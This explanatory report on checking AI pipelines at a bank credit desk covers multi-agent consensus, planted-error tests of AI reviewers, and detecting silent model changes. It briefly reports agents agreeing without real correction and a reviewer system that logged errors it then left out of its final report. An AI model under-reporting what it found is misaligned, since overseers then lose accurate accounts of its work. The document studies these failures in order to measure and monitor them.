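In some settings, larger models seem better at resisting wrong answers from their peers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that when seven peers gave a wrong answer, models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) went along with it 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for models with 4 billion or fewer. When three of the seven peers dissented, the rates fell to 1.3 percent for the large models and 15.2 percent for the small ones. Seeing a minority of peers dissent can therefore help a capable model keep its own answer.

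Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about large models in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. They gave 5,760 synthetic credit applications to four agents acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. The agents spoke in turn and the last one decided. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. With the largest models, the agents agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 percent of errors.

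Bajaj and colleagues interpret this as each agent copying the one before, but all four roles ran on the same model, so they might have agreed anyway. The paper gives the order effect in large models as 14 percentage points in one place and more than 21 in another. Letting the agents vote separately removed the effect, as it must when there is no order. But when a small model had to combine the separate votes, it approved about 98 percent of applications, including 95 percent of those with low credit scores, so collecting independent votes was of little use.

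How the desk combines opinions also determines whether anyone can find an overruled one later. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examines whether teams of medical agents suppress a correct minority view. It leaves out one system, ReConcile, because that system's last step only counts votes and produces no explanation to examine. A memo that said only "approved, 3–2" would also lack that explanation.

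### Opposed roles, vetoes and larger models

Giving agents opposing jobs is another way to keep them from agreeing too easily. In Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' system, planners push for completeness, executors for a practical result and critics for correctness. The planner sets the acceptance criteria before work begins, and a person approves them. Any critic can then reject the output in its own area and send it back. If critics reject it for conflicting reasons, the case goes to a person.

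A veto and a majority vote produce different errors. Suppose three critics err independently, each missing 30 percent of flawed memos and rejecting 10 percent of sound ones.

| Rule | Flawed memos that pass | Sound memos rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One critic decides | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Any of three can veto | 2.7% | 27.1% |

Correlated errors would shrink these differences. Even so, a veto suits a possible covenant breach, where a miss is expensive, and a vote suits questions of emphasis. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that their system catches more than 90 percent of errors before users see them, with 38.6 percent more overhead. They measured this on their own company's product, and the result does not show how much of the effect came from opposed roles and how much from extra checking.

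Pavlíček and colleagues made that comparison by giving open-weight models 300 claims to check, each with a packet that mixed relevant evidence with passages about other claims. In the Tribunal arrangement, two agents quote evidence for or against the claim, and code confirms that the quotations exist. An auditor then assesses what each quotation shows, without being told which side it was meant to support. Code derives a verdict from the auditor's assessments, or abstains.

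| Arrangement | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One model with 9 billion parameters | 186 |
| One model with 27 billion, same family | 156 |
| Majority of five readings by the smaller model | 196 |
| Tribunal run on the smaller model | 164 |
| Smaller model, overridden when the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 |

Adding roles helped about as much as asking the same model five times, at a similar cost. The Tribunal did badly alone because it abstained on 132 claims. When used to override other verdicts, it replaced seven correct verdicts with wrong ones but corrected a larger number.

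The larger model did worse because it was stricter. It answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller model, though its other verdicts were right slightly more often (81 against 75 percent). In one case the evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the two men convicted, so the larger model did not confirm the claim. A credit officer might prefer that caution. Pavlíček and colleagues developed their instructions on the smaller model and ran every model with extended reasoning switched off. Their result is a reason to test a larger model before paying for it, but it doesn't justify expecting the larger model to be worse.

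The Tribunal's results depended mostly on which model acted as auditor. An auditor from another family was no more independent. With one, the Tribunal was also wrong on 32 of the 59 claims that the larger model got wrong on its own, compared with 24 of 52 with an auditor from the same family. If the desk uses opposed roles, it should choose the auditor more carefully than the other roles and test candidates on credit memos.

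### Reading agreement and disagreement

Agreement between analyses is useful to a credit officer only if they could have disagreed, so they need to have been written separately, preferably from different evidence. The earlier example with five analysts shows how much the value of agreement depends on whether their errors are independent. When the analyses disagree, the officer learns something about the question as well as the answer.

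| How the five analysts split | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, a quarter of questions misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| 4–1 | 98.5% | 67.9% |
| 3–2 | 80.0% | 41.9% |

If five analysts make independent errors, a 3–2 majority is exactly as reliable as one analyst, because the two minority votes cancel two of the majority's. If some questions mislead most analysts, a 3–2 split suggests that the question may be one of them, and the minority is then more likely to be right. With such questions in the mix, even a unanimous vote is wrong about once in 21 cases, compared with once in 1,000 when errors are independent.

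The true mix of questions at the desk is unknown, so 41.9 percent is not a forecast. In *Minority Sentinel*, the minority was right in only about a quarter of the 2–1 splits, so siding with it by default would have been a mistake there too. It is better to treat a close split as a reason to find out what the analyses disagree about.

### A 3–2 split over the credit memo

Suppose the memo on the packaging manufacturer reaches final review with the wrong EBITDA, the mistaken claim about demand and no mention of the covenant. The pipeline runs five analyses of the proposed $20 million loan, all with access to the same files. Each analysis produces a recommendation, its main reason, the source of that reason and a confidence level before it has access to any other recommendation. This extends the isolation of a single checker to the whole group. A program saves the records.

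| Analysis | Recommendation | Main reason | Source it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approve | Debt would be 3.0 times EBITDA | Extraction table |
| B | Approve | Revenue rose 9 percent, so demand is growing | Market page |
| C | Approve | A ratio of 3.0 leaves room for a bad year | Extraction table |
| D | Decline | EBITDA fell to $12 million, so the ratio would be 4.0 | Annual report |
| E | Decline | An existing loan limits debt to 3.5 times EBITDA, and the memo omits this | Loan agreement |

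A vote would approve the loan, but the reasons behind the votes show that it should be rejected. A and C rely on the same entry in the same table, so their votes amount to one piece of evidence. D contradicts that entry, and anyone can check the annual report to see which is right. E's objection looks like a formality on its own, but combined with D's figure, it shows that the loan would breach the covenant. Neither dissenter found the breach alone, and counting votes would not have combined their findings.

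The desk should decide which disagreements stop a memo before it knows how any vote has turned out. Otherwise, someone who wants the loan to go ahead can always call an objection minor. Its rules might be these:

| Disagreement | What happens |
|---|---|
| A fact that a document can settle | The memo waits until someone has checked the document |
| A possible breach of a covenant, the law or the bank's policy | The memo waits, even if only one analysis raises it |
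| Risk grades two or more steps apart | The credit officer sees both analyses before any recommendation |
| A forecast or a matter of judgement | The memo goes ahead with the dissent attached |

The first two rules stop this memo. The reasons in each of the five analyses are shared with the others only after an analyst confirms the $12 million and the 3.5 limit. A recommendation may then be changed if the revision cites the document that prompted it, and the original record stays on file. All five analyses now recommend against the $20 million loan.

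They split again over a smaller one. A loan of $10 million would bring the company's debt to $38 million, or 3.2 times EBITDA, which is within the covenant. Three analyses support it. Two argue that a company selling 4 percent less packaging than last year doesn't need another production line. No document in the file can settle that, and another round of discussion would probably produce agreement without new information. The memo therefore goes to the credit officer with the majority's recommendation and a short dissent:

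> Two of five analyses oppose the smaller loan. Tonnage fell last year, and the new line would add capacity. If EBITDA fell by another $1.2 million, the company would breach its covenant. Signed orders for the new line's output would answer this objection.

The credit officer can then ask the company for those orders before deciding.

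## Testing the checks with planted errors

The desk's rules stop a memo over a covenant breach only if a check or an analysis detects the breach. So far, the share of errors that the desk's checks miss has been an assumption. The desk can't calculate it from its log, which contains only the errors that somebody caught. The bank can measure it by planting known errors in memos, running the checks and counting how many they find.

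### Building the test

The best source of errors to plant is the bank's own history. Credit officers have sent memos back, auditors have reported faults, and some loans have gone bad for reasons the memo should have mentioned. These cases show which errors occur at the desk and roughly how often. Asking a language model to invent errors is easier, but Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), who used models to plant errors in scientific papers, warn in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* that such errors may be the kind that models notice most easily.

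A first test might use 60 errors, 15 of each type.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong figure | EBITDA from the previous year's column |
| Wrong explanation | Higher revenue attributed to demand instead of prices |
| Overstatement | "Management expects new orders" becomes "the company has new orders" |
| Omission | No mention of the existing loan's debt limit |

Each error also needs separate ratings for the damage it could do and how easy it is to see. The wrong EBITDA is damaging and hard to see, while a misspelled company name is obvious and harmless. Published tests tend to use a single scale. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet et al., 2026) grades errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and its subtle errors include "affect" in place of "effect", which would not change anyone's decision. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada et al., 2026) grades a false statement by how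 closely it relates to a paper's main claims.

An editor then plants the errors in copies of finished memos that analysts have checked against the documents. In a real memo, the wrong EBITDA also changes the debt ratio, the risk grade and the summary. If the editor changes only one number, the memo contradicts itself, and a checker can catch the error without opening the annual report, so the editor must also change every passage that depends on that number. For an omission, the editor deletes every mention of the covenant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) found that models caught almost all of a first set of simple mistakes. Litvak then made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it.

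A second person should confirm that each planted error really is an error, and that the documents available to the checker prove it. Nguyen and colleagues audited 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, two not errors and five unclear. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) left the evidence contradicting each planted error in the paper, so that a careful reviewer had a fair chance of finding the error.

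The desk should plant only one or two errors in a memo, since a memo full of mistakes would put any checker on alert. Zubeldia and colleagues divided 12 errors among three copies of each paper for a similar reason, and kept a fourth copy unaltered to measure false alarms. The desk could take 60 old memos, plant the 60 errors in 40 of them and leave the other 20 unaltered.

The test has to be blind. File names, dates and instructions must look the same as in ordinary work, and the analysts who clear the alarms shouldn't know which memos are altered. Teo and colleagues point out that a reviewer could find the original paper online and compare the two versions. A checker with access to the bank's files could do the same, so it must not be able to open the original memos. A register should list every altered copy, so that nobody bases a loan on one.

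A planted error counts as found only if an alarm identifies both the right passage and the right problem. A comment that the revenue section "needs more detail" would not count as finding the mistaken claim about demand. Several alarms about one error count once. A model can match alarms to errors, but a person should check a sample of its decisions. When Teo and colleagues checked their scoring model, it recognised only 86.8 percent of correct finds. At that rate, a reviewer that found 81 percent of errors would appear to find about 70 percent.

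An alarm about unaltered text goes to an analyst, because it may have exposed a real error that everyone had missed. Crashed runs need a separate count. Song first scored 14 failed sessions as reviews that found nothing, and later excluded them. The desk shouldn't simply exclude its crashed runs, since a check that often crashes also lets errors through.

### How precise the result is

Suppose the checks find 42 of the 60 planted errors, a recall of 70 percent. Another 60 errors of the same kinds would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives a range for the true recall:

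(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed recall, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For 42 out of 60, the interval runs from about 57 to 80 percent. The intervals for single types of error are much wider.

| Type of error | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 14 of 15 | 93% | 70–99% |
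| Wrong explanation | 11 of 15 | 73% | 48–89% |
| Overstatement | 12 of 15 | 80% | 55–93% |
| Omission | 5 of 15 | 33% | 15–58% |
| All types | 42 of 60 | 70% | 57–80% |

These results would show that the checks are worse at finding omissions than wrong figures, but not whether explanations are harder to check than overstatements. If the desk planted 240 errors and recall stayed at 70 percent, the interval for overall recall would narrow to 64 to 75 percent.

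The formula treats every planted error as a separate trial. But a checker may do well or badly on a whole memo, so errors in the same memo add less information than errors in different ones. Zubeldia and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole papers when they calculate their intervals.

Overall recall also depends on the mix of errors. If 40 percent of the desk's real errors are omissions and the other three types make up 20 percent each, the same results give a recall of 63 percent. If 60 percent are wrong figures, 10 percent are omissions and the other two types make up 15 percent each, recall is 82 percent. The desk should therefore weight the results by how often each type has occurred in its memos.

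### What 70 percent means in a week of memos

The calculation also needs the false alarm rate, which comes from the 20 unaltered memos. They contain 1,000 claims, so if the checks wrongly flag 50, the rate is 5 percent. In the next example, 20 of the desk's 1,000 new claims in a week are wrong, slightly more than in the earlier examples.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
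| Flagged | 14 | 49 | 63 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 931 | 937 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The checks raise 63 alarms, of which only 14 are real, so precision is 22 percent. Precision is low even though the checker passes 95 percent of correct claims, because there are 49 times as many correct claims as wrong ones. Reviewing the 49 false alarms at five minutes each would take about four hours.

Six errors still reach the credit officer, though the number could be between four and nine because recall is uncertain. The share of wrong claims falls from 2 percent before the checks to 0.6 percent among the claims they did not flag. This reduction is useful, but an unflagged memo can still contain errors.

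Precision depends on how common errors are, so the desk can't take it directly from the planted-error test. To estimate precision, the desk should combine the test's recall and false alarm rate with an estimate of how common errors are in ordinary memos.

If the checks flagged 1 percent of correct claims instead of 5 percent, the desk would have only about 10 false alarms to review each week, and precision would rise to 59 percent. But a checker that raises fewer alarms usually finds fewer errors too, so the desk would need to remeasure recall after any such change.

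### Estimating the errors nobody found

The desk can also estimate how many errors remain in its real memos by giving them to two reviewers who work separately. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and check how many of them are in a second catch.

Suppose one reviewer finds *n₁* errors, the other finds *n₂*, and *m* errors are on both lists. If the reviewers' misses are unrelated, the second reviewer should find the same share of the first reviewer's errors as of all the errors, *N*:

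m / n₁ = n₂ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In Song's experiment, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 on both lists. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors in total. The two reviewers found 85 between them, so the estimate implies that they missed about 17. But the texts contained 150 planted errors, so they missed 65.

The estimate was too low because the reviewers tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 looked more thorough than it was because it found 62.5 percent of the errors that Claude had found, but only 43 percent of all the errors.

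The method can fail almost completely when some errors are very easy to find and others very hard. In the earlier example, two models each missed 10 percent of the easy errors and 90 percent of the hard ones. Out of 100 errors, 75 of them easy, each model would find 70, with 61 on both lists. The estimate from the formula would be 80 errors. The models would find 79 between them, so the desk would conclude that one error remained when there were 21.

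The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum when both reviewers are language models. But it can be too high if one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on omissions, because their lists will hardly overlap. Only confirmed errors should go into the formula, since a false alarm from one reviewer increases *n₁* or *n₂* but not *m*. The estimate is also unstable when the counts are small. If two reviewers find 14 and 12 errors, the estimate is 17 if ten are shared and 21 if eight are.

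### Which errors AI reviewers miss

Most recent evidence from planted errors comes from scientific peer review, where some conferences have started to use AI reviewers. Scientific papers resemble credit memos because both combine figures, explanations and conclusions that have to agree.

Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and compared 11 AI reviewers. The best, GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning, caught 71, and the weakest, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The confidence interval for a score of 71 out of 100 is 61 to 79 percent, so another test could easily rank the leading systems differently.

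All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. Litvak had removed from one paper a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of a plan registered before the study. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers selected the results that suited them. A careful reviewer would have asked about the missing information. Litvak does not report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the result doesn't give a recall rate for them.

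Together, the 11 systems made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, although many were probably duplicates. Litvak did not check which comments were correct. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments and caught 71 of the planted errors. Some of its other comments may have pointed to genuine faults in the original papers.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar benefit from pooling in a test that covered eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. The best single-model arrangement, GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview, found 71.6 percent of the planted errors, while six models together found 83.3 percent. OpenAIReview is an open-source system from a university laboratory in Chicago, not from the company OpenAI. With it, GPT-5.5 caught 85 percent of errors in experimental design or analysis and 83 percent of false claims, but only 47 percent of small changes to equations and numbers. Nguyen and colleagues doubted most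 whether some of the numerical errors and false claims were valid, so the 47 percent figure may partly reflect flaws in the test.

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and varied how conspicuous the errors were. Among numerical errors, a subtle one might change the second decimal in the summary but not in the main text, a clear one might turn −1.5 into −5.1, and a blatant one might turn 14 galaxies into 140. Recall generally rose with severity, though the three strongest systems still found 57 to 73 percent of the subtle errors, and some weak systems missed nearly all the blatant ones. The systems ranked in a similar order at each severity level, which suggests that evaluators could use a bank of planted errors to compare candidate systems even if its severity ratings were imperfect.

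Teo and colleagues found a similar pattern using their scale. They planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers on artificial intelligence, and reviewers caught more of the ones affecting a main claim than of the ones in minor details. That is helpful if errors near the conclusion do the most damage, but at the credit desk an apparently minor entry in an extraction table can determine the risk grade.

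Errors of direction and cause may be especially hard to catch. The two models in Alharbi's test, reviewing without special instructions, never noticed when a paper reversed a trend, such as by claiming that accuracy fell when the table showed it rising. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested reviewers on 115 papers with one logical error each, and the best reviewer found 27 percent of the errors. Its analysis of the failures lists overlooked conflicts between numbers and mistakes about the direction of cause and effect. The memo's mistaken claim about demand is a somewhat different error, because it names the wrong cause for the rise in revenue.

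### Why the results differ so widely

In these tests, reviewers found anywhere from about 1 to 81 percent of the planted errors. Much of the difference comes from the choice of model. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence request to review a paper. On astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. The gaps were about as large on machine learning papers.

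Alharbi used two older open-weight models, and the best system in Fang and colleagues' test ran on a small 8-billion-parameter model. The low scores in both studies are therefore poor evidence about the strongest current models. Results for GPT-5.5 are much more consistent across studies.

| Test | GPT-5.5 with the simpler arrangement | GPT-5.5 with the best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 66% | 71% |
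| Nguyen and colleagues | 60% | 72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 61% | 69% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 64% | 81% |

These arrangements differ in whether the model reasoned at length in Litvak's test, and in the instructions or surrounding software in the other tests. GPT-5.5 still missed between a fifth and two fifths of the errors in every case.

#### Instructions and required steps

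Telling a reviewer to verify what it reads can help it detect many more errors. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers. Models given an ordinary request for a review detected 12.1 percent of the errors. When also told to compare the numbers in the summary with the results, and the descriptions of figures with the figures themselves, the models detected 22.2 percent but still missed most.

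Zubeldia and colleagues saw a larger effect with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When they replaced the one-sentence request with detailed instructions, its recall rose by 32 percentage points on astrophysics papers and 39 points on machine learning papers. The agent could run code, but it only read the astrophysics papers when given the short request. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 programs to test the papers' calculations. GPT-5.5, which was already strong, gained less than one point on astrophysics but 17 on machine learning from the same instructions.

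Instructions don't guarantee that an agent will use its tools. Claude Code could have downloaded the work cited in the astrophysics papers, but it never did, even with detailed instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, retrieves cited papers as a required step. It found 46.7 percent of errors about cited work, compared with 26.7 percent for Claude Code. The desk should likewise have a program open the annual report and put the relevant page in the checker's context, instead of leaving that choice to the checker.

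More material can also make a reviewer worse at finding errors. Alharbi found that the odds of detecting an error were about 1.5 times higher when the models received only the text than when they also received the figures. The models also gave higher scores to papers with figures. When they had no figures, half of their reviews described figures anyway.

#### Types of error and rules for scoring

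Errors with similar names can differ greatly in how hard they are to detect. One of Alharbi's models detected only 1 to 3 percent of numerical contradictions, while the strongest systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' test found 80 to 91 percent of numerical errors. Some of that gap comes from the models, but a percentage that no longer matches two numbers in the same sentence is also easier to catch than a headline figure that conflicts with a table ten pages later.

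Scoring rules can change a result even when the reviewer notices the same errors. Teo and colleagues count a contradiction as found if any one of four reviews identifies it. Fang and colleagues count an error only if it appears among the weaknesses in the final review, and their system had recorded some errors in its working log without reporting them. The desk should score both the log and the final list of alarms. If an error appears only in the log, the checker detected it, and its rules about what to report should be improved.

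Some reviewers also limit how much they report. Reviewer3 found 26.5 percent of the errors planted by Nguyen and colleagues, who note that it usually gives only the five to ten comments it ranks highest. That limit partly explains its low recall. A credit officer might prefer a short list, but the desk would need to know that many lesser errors had been left out.

False alarms are harder to compare because the two rates have different denominators. Most systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' test had a false-positive rate below 10 percent, meaning that fewer than 10 percent of their alarms were clearly false. The desk's 5 percent is the share of correct claims that were wrongly flagged. By the researchers' measure, the desk's rate would be 78 percent, or 49 of its 63 alarms.

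The models that judged the false alarms often disagreed, too. Correlations between their verdicts on general issues ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 when they judged whether a reviewer had found a planted error. Without an answer key, it is often unclear whether a comment is wrong or merely minor.

Nguyen and colleagues classified 283 comments that OpenAIReview users had voted against and found that 38.5 percent were false alarms, 17.3 percent were trivial and 15.2 percent asked for unreasonable detail. Users had voted on only 2.5 percent of all comments, so these figures show what annoyed users but don't measure the system's precision.

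### Real errors may be harder to find

A planted-error test assumes that real errors are about as easy to find as planted ones. Teo and colleagues provide the best evidence against that assumption. Their own reviewing system found more than 70 percent of the planted contradictions that undermined a paper's main claim. On papers that had been withdrawn from an online archive, and whose authors had explained what was wrong, it identified the stated error in 16 percent of cases, or 26 percent if raising a similar concern also counted. The other three systems found at most 9 percent by the stricter measure and 18 percent by the looser one.

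These results do not show that real errors are three or four times as hard to find, because the 70 percent covers only the most serious contradictions, while the withdrawn papers contained errors of many kinds. Most of those papers were also about theoretical mathematics or physics, whereas Teo and colleagues compared systems built for machine learning. Some authors' explanations were vague too. One mentioned only a flaw in a particular lemma, and the scoring model rejected a review that criticised the same lemma.

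But some of the difference probably comes from the planted errors themselves. Human raters judged that 34 percent of a sample of 50 did not fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences, so a reviewer may notice the awkward join before the error. Real errors are also what remains after authors have checked their own work and removed many of the obvious mistakes. Similarly, errors in the desk's finished memos have passed the checks at every earlier handoff, which an editor's planted errors skip.

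If the desk's checks find 14 real errors in a week and their recall is 70 percent, the memos contained about 20 errors. If recall on real errors is only 35 percent, the memos contained about 40, and about 26 of them reached the credit officer.

### What peer-review tests can say about credit advice

The results from scientific papers are better evidence of which kinds of error are harder to catch than of the recall a bank should expect. Litvak's uncaught omissions fit the low detection rate for missing functions in Song's experiment, although the texts and models were different. A bank therefore has good reason to expect omissions to be hard to catch, but no reason to expect a recall of exactly 71 percent.

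An AI reviewer of a scientific paper usually has only the paper, so it has to look for contradictions and implausible statements. The desk's checker also has the annual report and the loan agreements. The nearest equivalent is Zubeldia and colleagues' test of claims about cited work, where the reviewer could compare a claim with its source. Retrieving the source seemed to help in astrophysics but made no clear difference in machine learning, perhaps because the models already knew much of that literature. They are unlikely to know a private company's accounts, so the astrophysics result is probably more relevant to the desk's checker.

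Even there, Skepthical missed more than half of the errors about cited work. One likely reason is that it checks at most 13 statements per paper, so it may never have examined some of the altered ones. The desk can avoid this problem by listing the figures and conditions that determine the risk grade and requiring a comparison for each.

The desk also has an advantage in catching omissions over a reviewer of a new experiment, who has to imagine what the authors might have left out. The desk's written rules already list much of what a credit memo must contain. The desk should plant some omissions that its rules cover and some that they don't, such as a pending lawsuit or the loss of a major customer. Otherwise the test would measure only whether the rules work as written.

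Litvak notes that publishing a set of planted errors destroys its value as a test. Using the test memos to adjust the checker's instructions would do the same, so the bank should keep a separate set of memos for that purpose. Real errors should gradually replace invented ones. When a mistake is found in a memo that has already passed, someone can rerun the checks on the original memo, record whether they catch the mistake this time, and add the memo to the next test.

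## Detecting that a model in the pipeline has changed

A planted-error test measures the pipeline as it was on the day of the test. If one of its models changes a month later, the desk no longer knows what share of errors its checks miss. It may not hear about the change, because the models run on a provider's servers and the desk uses them through an API, an interface that lets one program use another.

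### How a model changes while its name stays the same

The model name in the desk's request may be an alias, which the provider moves to a newer version from time to time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces one alias, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat, through ten releases in nineteen months. A fixed version usually has a dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07.

A model's answers can change even when its name stays the same. Further training alters the model's numerical parameters, called weights. Compression stores the weights less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run but can change what it writes. A server fault can spoil the output even when the weights are intact. The provider can also reword the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, or send some requests to another model.

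The best-known early evidence is a 2023 comparison by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the versions were explicitly different, although *Test Before You Deploy* describes the drop as happening without a change of version. The comparison therefore shows how much two versions can differ, not that OpenAI changed a model secretly. It also doesn't prove that GPT-4 became worse at programming, since correct code fails such a test if the model adds a sentence of explanation.

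More recent evidence comes closer to showing a silent change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The name was an alias, so the provider could update the model behind it.

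### Faults that Anthropic's own tests missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes server faults that worsened answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. From 5 August, 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic then raised that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A bug in the software that prepares the models for Google's chips sometimes discarded the most probable next word, and the same request could work once and fail the next time.

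Suppose the desk's five components had all used Sonnet 4, with one request each per memo. At a misrouting rate of 0.8 percent, about 4 percent of memos would have involved at least one misrouted request. At a rate of 16 percent, the share would have risen to 58 percent. Not every misrouted request leads to a wrong claim. The affected requests would also probably have clustered in fewer memos, because Anthropic's system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same servers.

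Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users had complained since early August, but at first their reports looked like normal variation.

The users were right in this case, but complaints alone don't reliably show that a model has changed. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reports on a study of more than 1.2 million votes comparing pairs of AI answers. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes that rated both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, apparently because people had become harder to please.

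Anthropic's later *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces further complaints to changes in products built around the models. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool to make it faster. A bug also discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic also added a system prompt instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm from that instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation.

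None of this affected the API, so testing the API would not have detected it. The desk therefore has to test each model through the same product and with the same settings that it uses for memos.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model developers and seven companies that host models on what they publish about changes. All nine developers offer versioned names, but only five document how to tie a request to a fixed version, and only two publish a list of the versions their aliases currently point to. Eight keep a public changelog, which typically covers launches and prices better than changes in behaviour. Seven publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one the developer evaluated.

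The scorecard measures published information, so a low score doesn't show that a company changes its models secretly. One person did the scoring, although a co-author audited the evidence. Still, the scores show that a dated name is only the provider's assurance that the model hasn't changed. Better evidence is technically possible, since Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, much like the digital fingerprint the desk keeps for its documents.

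The same model can also behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. The bank should treat a change of host as a change of model.

Six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or competing uses, and some of these terms might also cover a customer's own tests. The bank's contract should explicitly allow such tests, name a fixed model version and require notice before the provider changes it.

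### Re-running a fixed set of questions

The most familiar test is to put the same questions to the model before and after a suspected change and compare the scores. Suppose the desk has 200 questions about old annual reports, and the model answered 170 correctly in June and 166 in July, a drop of two percentage points. But 14 answers went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, so 24 outcomes, or 12 percent, changed.

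Some of those outcomes would have changed anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan reports that in the 2023 study of ChatGPT, the same version gave different answers to the same question 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time. At 7 percent, an unchanged model would produce about 14 changed outcomes. The chance of 24 or more would be below 1 percent, so the model has probably changed.

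The desk would have good evidence that the model had changed, but almost none that it had become worse. If each changed outcome were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would occur 54 percent of the time.

A question set can cover the desk's real work, which is its main advantage over the cheaper tests. But detecting a small change takes many questions, and the desk pays for all of them each time it runs the set.

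### Comparing samples of output

Questions with no right answer can still reveal that a model has changed, because models pick some options more often than others and the pattern varies between models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that asks a model to choose from short lists, such as sets of numbers or colours. The audit sends 250 requests across five questions, compares how often each option appears with records from a trusted source, and combines the results into one p-value.

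Miao and colleagues report that their test had high detection rates across 240 cases in which one of 16 models replaced another, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. They designed the test to catch resellers that secretly supply a cheaper model, which is a larger change than a minor update. For some models, different settings alone triggered an alarm, although the model was the same.

An older method, Model Equality Testing, compares longer pieces of text. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tested it, it was poor at detecting smaller changes to a model.

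### Tracking the probability of one word

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then choosing one. Some APIs return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, in the form of logarithms. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use them to test for a change:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
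2. Collect ten such responses from each of the two periods under comparison.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Calculate *S*, the average difference between the two periods over all *n* tokens.

S = (1/n) × Σ |averageᵢ(before) − averageᵢ(after)|

For example, if three tokens' averages change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0, *S* is 0.1. To test whether that is unusual, a program repeatedly shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups and recalculates *S* each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an *S* at least as large as the original. The test needs several responses because log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly due to other requests the server is processing.

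The letter "x" can work as a test input for detecting a change, even though it has nothing to do with credit, because training or compression usually alters weights throughout the model. This slightly shifts the model's probabilities after almost any input.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They trained some versions further on a single example, added random noise to the weights of others, and removed some of the weights from others. The table measures detection quality as the AUROC for telling altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly monitoring at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

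| Test | Detection quality | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
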